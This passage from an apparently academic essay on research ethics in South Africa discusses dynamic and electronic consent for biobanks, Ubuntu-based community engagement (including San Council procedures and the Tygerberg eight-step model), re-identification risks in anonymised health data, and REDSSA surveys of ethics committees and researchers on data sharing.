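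Messages can also threaten privacy, since a request about an HIV study could reveal a donor's status to anyone who shares the phone. Moodley and Singh reply that biobanks would use secure platforms and contact donors discreetly, "only when absolutely necessary". This reduces the risk, but contacting donors so rarely is hard to reconcile with asking half of them about every reuse. A neutral message that asks the donor to log in would be safer, though it would again exclude people without internet access.

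### Electronic consent in a vaccine trial

Moodley also conceived a survey on electronic consent and co-wrote the resulting paper, *Electronic consent in a COVID-19 vaccine implementation trial in South Africa* (Nair, Kabanda and colleagues, 2022). The survey covered 1,025 people who had joined the Sisonke trial, which gave health workers a Covid-19 vaccine before the national roll-out. The respondents had consented online, and 85.2% found this acceptable.

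The respondents were health professionals and academics, and about 94% had their own device and internet access. Nair and colleagues warn that these respondents do not represent the people who usually join trials in South Africa. Approval may also have been unusually high because the trial was the only way to get a vaccine, which 82.3% gave as a reason for joining. Some respondents said they had no real choice.

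Even in this favourable group, electronic consent did not ensure that people were well informed. About 72% had read the consent document thoroughly, and only a quarter knew the study would last two years. More than a third had been unable to discuss the trial with research staff.

The trial's text messages are more relevant to dynamic consent. When new information changed the balance of risks and benefits, about two-thirds of respondents said they had received a text about it, and half of all respondents had read the information. The respondents were medically trained and had already been vaccinated. Donors who gave blood years ago have less reason to open a message about a new study, so a biobank should expect fewer of them to respond.

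The trial did not test dynamic consent, because participants consented only to the trial and not to later uses of their samples or data. But it suggests that a South African biobank should not rely on phones alone. Nair and colleagues recommend printed material for people without internet access or digital skills, and contact with the research team throughout a study. Prinsen similarly suggests that dynamic consent could supplement broad or traditional informed consent.

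Phones may be more useful for keeping people informed than for asking permission. In the meta-consent study, many participants cared more about openness than about the consent process. Six of the 20 tuberculosis participants wanted news without having to make another decision, and a biobank could meet that wish with an occasional text or letter. If a message got lost, the donor would miss some news, but the biobank would not have to guess what the lack of a reply meant.

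## Community engagement and protection in data-intensive research

Moodley and Beyer (2019), in *Tygerberg Research Ubuntu-Inspired Community Engagement Model*, argue that genetic research needs community engagement as well as a well-designed consent form. Researchers should work with the people a study concerns before, during and after it, so that those people can shape it. Engagement gives donors more time and help to understand the science on the form. Genetic results also affect people who never signed one, because relatives share much of their DNA and a finding about a disease can stigmatise a whole group.

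### Ubuntu and relative solidarity

Moodley and Beyer base their approach on Ubuntu, a southern African idea often expressed as "a person is a person through other persons". On this view, people become who they are through their relationships, so giving blood for genetic research is not a purely private decision.

Moodley and Beyer adopt "relative solidarity", a term from a 2018 paper by Ogunrin and others. It treats the common good and individual rights as separate claims, neither of which automatically takes priority. Some other versions of communal thinking put the good of the group ahead of the individual, which would be a dangerous basis for consent because a chief or a majority could agree to give away other people's blood. Relative solidarity also allows for differences between generations, since older Africans more often reason communally and younger ones tend to value personal autonomy.

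Relative solidarity leaves open what should happen when a community favours a study but one of its members does not. The San people of South Africa have a procedure for settling such cases.

### Council, vote and individual consent

Researchers who want to work with a San community must first get the agreement of the San Council. The community then discusses the plan and votes on whether to take part. Either the council or the community can stop a study, but even if both agree, researchers still need each participant's individual consent.

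A dispute over four San genomes published in 2010 shows why the extra steps are needed. Sallah, Tarmoun and colleagues (2026) recount in *Biobanking across Africa* that San communities objected to the use of verbal consent, to pejorative descriptions and to cultural details unrelated to the findings. Four donors can consent to the publication of their own genomes, but not on behalf of everyone else the paper describes.

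A drawback of the procedure is that people who want to join a study cannot do so if their community votes against it. That seems acceptable in genetic research on a small group, where the risks fall on the whole group. It would be harder to justify in a study that affected only the people who joined.

Other forms of prior permission are more troubling. *Rules of engagement* (Staunton, Tindana and colleagues, 2018), which Moodley co-wrote, reports interviews with 17 specialists in biobanking and community engagement. Some said that in patriarchal communities a husband or father may have to agree before a woman can. Staunton and colleagues say researchers must respect such traditions. But requiring a husband's or father's permission lets one person veto a woman's decision, whereas she has a vote in a community meeting. She may also find it hard to refuse once he has agreed.

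### Eight steps at the Tygerberg biobank

Most donors in South African cities have no equivalent of the San Council. When Moodley's team asked people around Tygerberg Hospital in Cape Town what their community was, they mostly described those who lived nearby, though some included their church, family and friends elsewhere. Moodley and Beyer designed their model for this kind of urban setting, with a grant from the US National Institutes of Health and in partnership with the hospital's biobank. It has eight steps:

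1. Map the groups that the study might concern, for example by location, age and literacy.
2. Decide how widely to engage, and plan for it.
3. Approach communities early, ideally before settling the research question.
4. Design the methods of engagement with the community.
5. Treat the knowledge that results as jointly owned.
6. Involve the community at every stage, not only during recruitment.
7. Evaluate the engagement and adapt it.
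8. Discuss the results with the community, then share them more widely.

Early engagement matters because people can still change the study. A research ethics committee may take months to approve a large project, and Moodley and Beyer suggest using that time to ask people about hypothetical cases, such as whether they would accept broad consent. At Tygerberg, early conversations revealed objections that a standard form would probably have missed. One member of the biobank's community advisory board explained that some Xhosa people consider blood sacred and think it dangerous for someone else to keep it. Another said that some donors would first have to ask their elders what the ancestors would think.

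The team also made an educational video about a patient who considers giving a sample to the biobank. Board members, nurses, scientists and clinicians worked on the script together, partly through a WhatsApp group. Board members, biobank staff and medical students played the parts instead of professional actors, because the team wanted a more realistic picture.

The board members who appeared in the video then demanded to be paid as professional actors. Moodley and Beyer present this as a case of the line blurring between engagement and paid work. They also worry that payment for attending meetings, which is standard in South Africa, attracts unemployed people who see the board as a source of income. The demand was awkward but not unreasonable. The biobank staff in the video presumably had salaries, and a project that promises joint ownership should expect its partners to ask what their work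 is worth. Moodley and Beyer advise being explicit about payment, which would have helped if the team had done so before filming.

While writing pamphlets, the team found that local languages had no words for genes, and that even young English speakers with a high school education understood little about them. Participants blamed the teaching of genetics at school. The team therefore looked beyond the biobank and approached the education department, which helped arrange a workshop with 100 biology teachers in the Western Cape. The teachers contributed ideas for a new genetics curriculum, and the team tried out an activity book with high school learners. This work doesn't help patients who are about to sign a consent form, but it may help future donors more than further edits to the form would.

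### Token engagement and untested effects

Moodley and Beyer accept that much engagement is token. Researchers often arrive after they have made the important decisions, and engagement is among the first things they cut when money runs short. The usual method in South Africa is a community advisory board, which cannot veto a study and may represent the community poorly. Researchers may choose members who are easy to reach, and the poorest people cannot spare the time or afford the travel.

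To counter this, Moodley and Beyer want funders to require a budget for engagement, and ethics committees to require an engagement plan in every community-based study. A protected budget would prevent some of the cuts, but a compulsory plan could easily become a formality. They also propose, more ambitiously, that well-informed community groups become oversight committees that work alongside ethics committees. This would give communities some of the power that advisory boards lack.

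Staunton and colleagues' interviewees thought that engagement should also extend beyond the community to policymakers, funders, scientists and health workers. One researcher pointed out that nobody had taught genomics to the nurses who recruit donors. Another doubted that the community fully understood broad consent, but said that about 90% of people would give a sample because of the relationship the researcher had built with them. Engagement can therefore persuade people to take part without helping them understand what they are agreeing to.

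Staunton and colleagues acknowledge that their results were biased in favour of engagement because the interviewees were mostly senior researchers who already practised it. Sallah and colleagues are more sceptical, citing a health screening and biobank project in KwaZulu-Natal where some participants thought they had only enrolled for a free health check. They warn that even people who say they understand such a study may recall nothing about the biobank.

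Sallah and colleagues argue that donors trust the nurse or doctor they know, but that this trust cannot extend to the committees, foreign partners and companies that may handle a sample later. They think outreach is necessary but not enough, and want governments to license biobanks, keep a public record of transfers and punish breaches. The Sanger dispute supports their argument, because good relations between donors and local researchers could not determine what happened to the samples in Britain.

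It is also unclear how well the Tygerberg model works. Moodley and Beyer say it still needs evaluation and may not suit rural areas. They built the model from the work at Tygerberg, so that work cannot also serve as a test of it. They explain how the team made the video and pamphlets, but don't report whether donors who used them understood more. A biobank could find out by giving the materials to some donors and not others, then asking both groups a few weeks later what they had agreed to.

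### Explaining genes and data in many languages

Translation alone cannot solve the language problem if the other language has no equivalent word. Staunton and colleagues report that many African languages lack terms for "gene", "DNA" and "biobank". Their interviewees suggested comparisons, such as using recipes to explain genetics. Moodley and Beyer found family trees useful, because patients could see which relatives resembled one another and which illnesses they shared.

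In *Understanding and processing informed consent during data-intensive health research in sub-Saharan Africa* (2025), Omutoko, Chingarande and colleagues, including Moodley, suggest using icons, drawings and multimedia because Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, and developing terms and translating forms for all of them may be unaffordable or impractical. These formats could also help people who read poorly.

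A drawing can easily show a medical record travelling from a clinic to a computer abroad, but it is much harder to draw a study that nobody has thought of yet, and such unforeseen studies are the main difficulty with broad consent. Pictures can also persuade, for example if every patient in them is smiling. Omutoko and colleagues ask ethics committees to explore whether these aids are ethical and effective, and regard them as only one part of the consent process.

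### Why removing names is not enough

When researchers cannot explain every future use of data, they often promise to protect participants by removing names. Cengiz, Kabanda and Moodley (2024), in *Cross-border data sharing through the lens of research ethics committee members*, distinguish three ways of doing this. De-identified data lack obvious identifiers, such as names. Pseudonymised data replace the name with a code, but someone with the right additional information can still trace the person. With anonymised data, identifying the person is supposed to be impossible, or at least implausible.

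Suppose the AI team in the earlier example receives the records of all 500 tuberculosis patients without their names. Each record gives the patient's sex, one of six age bands, one of ten clinics and the month of diagnosis within a single year. That makes 1,440 possible combinations. If the patients were spread across them at random, about 70% would be the only person in the study with their combination. Anyone who knew that a neighbour had taken part, and knew those four facts about them, could probably find the neighbour's record and read their HIV test result.

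The team could leave out the month, which would reduce the number of combinations to 120, with about four patients in each. The patients would be safer, but the AI model could no longer learn whether the disease varied by season. The protection would also be incomplete, because the neighbour's status would still be obvious if all four patients in the group had HIV.

The problem has also arisen in a real study. One committee member whom Cengiz and colleagues interviewed had worked on a study of people with HIV, and a journal asked the study team for its full interview transcripts. The team refused because readers might have recognised some participants even without their names. The same committee member feared that linked databases could connect people to their genetic code.

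AI may make it easier to match health data to the people they came from. Moodley and Rennie (2023), in *The many faces of the big data revolution in health*, report the view of two South African colleagues, Obasa and Palk, that POPIA does not account for re-identification by AI systems that search health databases. The Act exempts data that nobody can re-identify when researchers share them, but those data may become identifiable a few years later.

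Even perfect anonymity would protect only individuals. If a study links tuberculosis or HIV to a particular township, everyone who lives there may face stigma, whether or not they took part. Removing names does not prevent this, which strengthens the case for consulting the community about what researchers publish.

An alternative is to control who can use the data. In *Cultivating an equity-oriented data sharing culture for African health research initiatives*, Munung, Ewuoso and colleagues propose combining controlled access with dynamic consent and benefit sharing. This requires institutions that can judge requests and enforce conditions, which many African institutions may not yet be able to do.

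### What REDSSA found

REDSSA has studied how ready those institutions are. It belongs to DS-I Africa, a programme that the US National Institutes of Health launched to promote the use of large datasets in African health research. The programme pairs ethics projects with scientific ones. REDSSA's partner is INFORM-Africa, which uses large datasets to study problems such as Covid-19 and HIV in Nigeria and South Africa.

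*Exploring perspectives of research ethics committee members on the governance* (Cengiz, Kabanda and colleagues, 2023) reports on REDSSA's 2022 survey of 140 ethics committee members from 34 countries. Two-thirds had at least some difficulty reviewing studies that involved data sharing, and 64% said their institution had no data access committee. The paper also reports that 64% lacked experience with data-intensive studies, though this seems to reflect how seldom they saw such studies rather than a test of their skill. The paper gives both 14% and 32% as the share who had received no training, so the correct figure is unclear.

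Most worryingly, when Cengiz and colleagues checked the answers of 107 members who had said definitely whether their country had a data protection law, 26 were wrong. Sixteen of them thought their country had such a law when it did not, and they may have approved studies in the belief that participants had legal protection.

In a second survey, of 160 researchers in 43 countries, *Data sharing and data governance in sub-Saharan Africa* (Kabanda, Cengiz and colleagues, 2023) found that 38.8% shared most of their data informally, by email or through services such as Dropbox. When asked in an open question how they protected data when sharing it, most reported no particular steps. Some may have taken steps without describing them, but sending health data by email suggests limited care.

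Of the researchers, 41.3% were also willing to exchange their data for commercial purposes. In their review, Olsen and colleagues found the public more reluctant. The questions differed, so the results are not strictly comparable, but researchers should not assume that participants share their views on commercial use.

REDSSA followed the surveys with longer interviews. Cengiz and colleagues spoke to 20 committee members, each from a different country. Several stressed that researchers should tell participants about data sharing when they ask for consent. One said that participants do not always know their data will be shared, that researchers cannot trace them later to ask, and that there was no obvious solution. Another described a student who took specimens from a hospital to another country for a doctorate without the patients' consent. The members disagreed about who should review data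 transfer agreements, the contracts that govern shared data. Some preferred ethics committees, while others wanted data access committees with legal expertise. A few did not know what a data access committee was.

For *Data as scientific currency*, Chabilall, Brown and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 researchers from 16 countries, who described similar gaps. One asked who should decide about sharing, the researcher or the ethics committee, if participants had never heard that their data might be shared. Another said that committees ask how a study will share its results and benefit the population, but nobody later checks whether it did. A third asked whether people who gave genetic data for research had agreed to a company using it to develop a product.

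However, many of the researchers' worries were about their own careers. They feared that better-funded scientists would publish first or use their data without credit. These complaints are legitimate, especially given the history of foreign researchers treating African colleagues as data collectors, but a researcher who withholds data for these reasons protects participants only by accident. In Kabanda and colleagues' survey, 89.4% of respondents were happy to exchange their data for co-authorship, which would solve the researchers' problem without giving participants any more say.

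No research participants were questioned in the two surveys or the two sets of interviews, so the findings about participants' knowledge are second-hand, although they fit the confusion in KwaZulu-Natal. The interviews included only one person per country, all English speakers, and REDSSA found many of them through Stellenbosch University's networks. The interviews are useful for identifying problems, but not for estimating how common they are.

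### Engagement when nobody has signed a form

Some data-intensive research does not involve a consent form. Health researchers can use mobile phone data to track people's movements during an epidemic, and Moodley and Rennie note that phone users typically do not know this. They argue that community awareness and input are crucial to public trust in such cases. REDSSA has tried crowdsourcing, in which members of the public enter their ideas in a contest, to find out how best to engage communities in data science. Other contributors to the journal issue that Moodley and Rennie introduce suggest ethics advisory committees whose members genuinely represent the community.

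That community would be hard to identify. The patients around Tygerberg Hospital at least share a neighbourhood and a health service, but millions of phone users may have little in common except a network provider. Some of them can learn through a contest that the research exists, but a contest cannot let them decide about it collectively, as a San community does when it votes.

*Trust as moral currency* (Brown, Chabilall and colleagues, 2024) separately reports possible solutions that the 16 researchers also discussed. Some wanted community members to help write guidelines on data sharing. One described returning to the Kalahari to share a publication with San people, and giving half the money from a research award to the San Council. Brown and colleagues conclude that trust and research integrity matter more than the security that laws provide.

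That conclusion is more persuasive when a researcher knows the community than when a dataset passes through several institutions. Patients cannot judge the integrity of people they will never meet, so they need rules and someone to enforce them. Mwinsa, Ferguson and Griffiths (2026), writing about HIV data in sub-Saharan Africa, combine the two approaches. They want both accountability to communities, rooted in Ubuntu, and transparent agreements and benefit sharing that communities can enforce.
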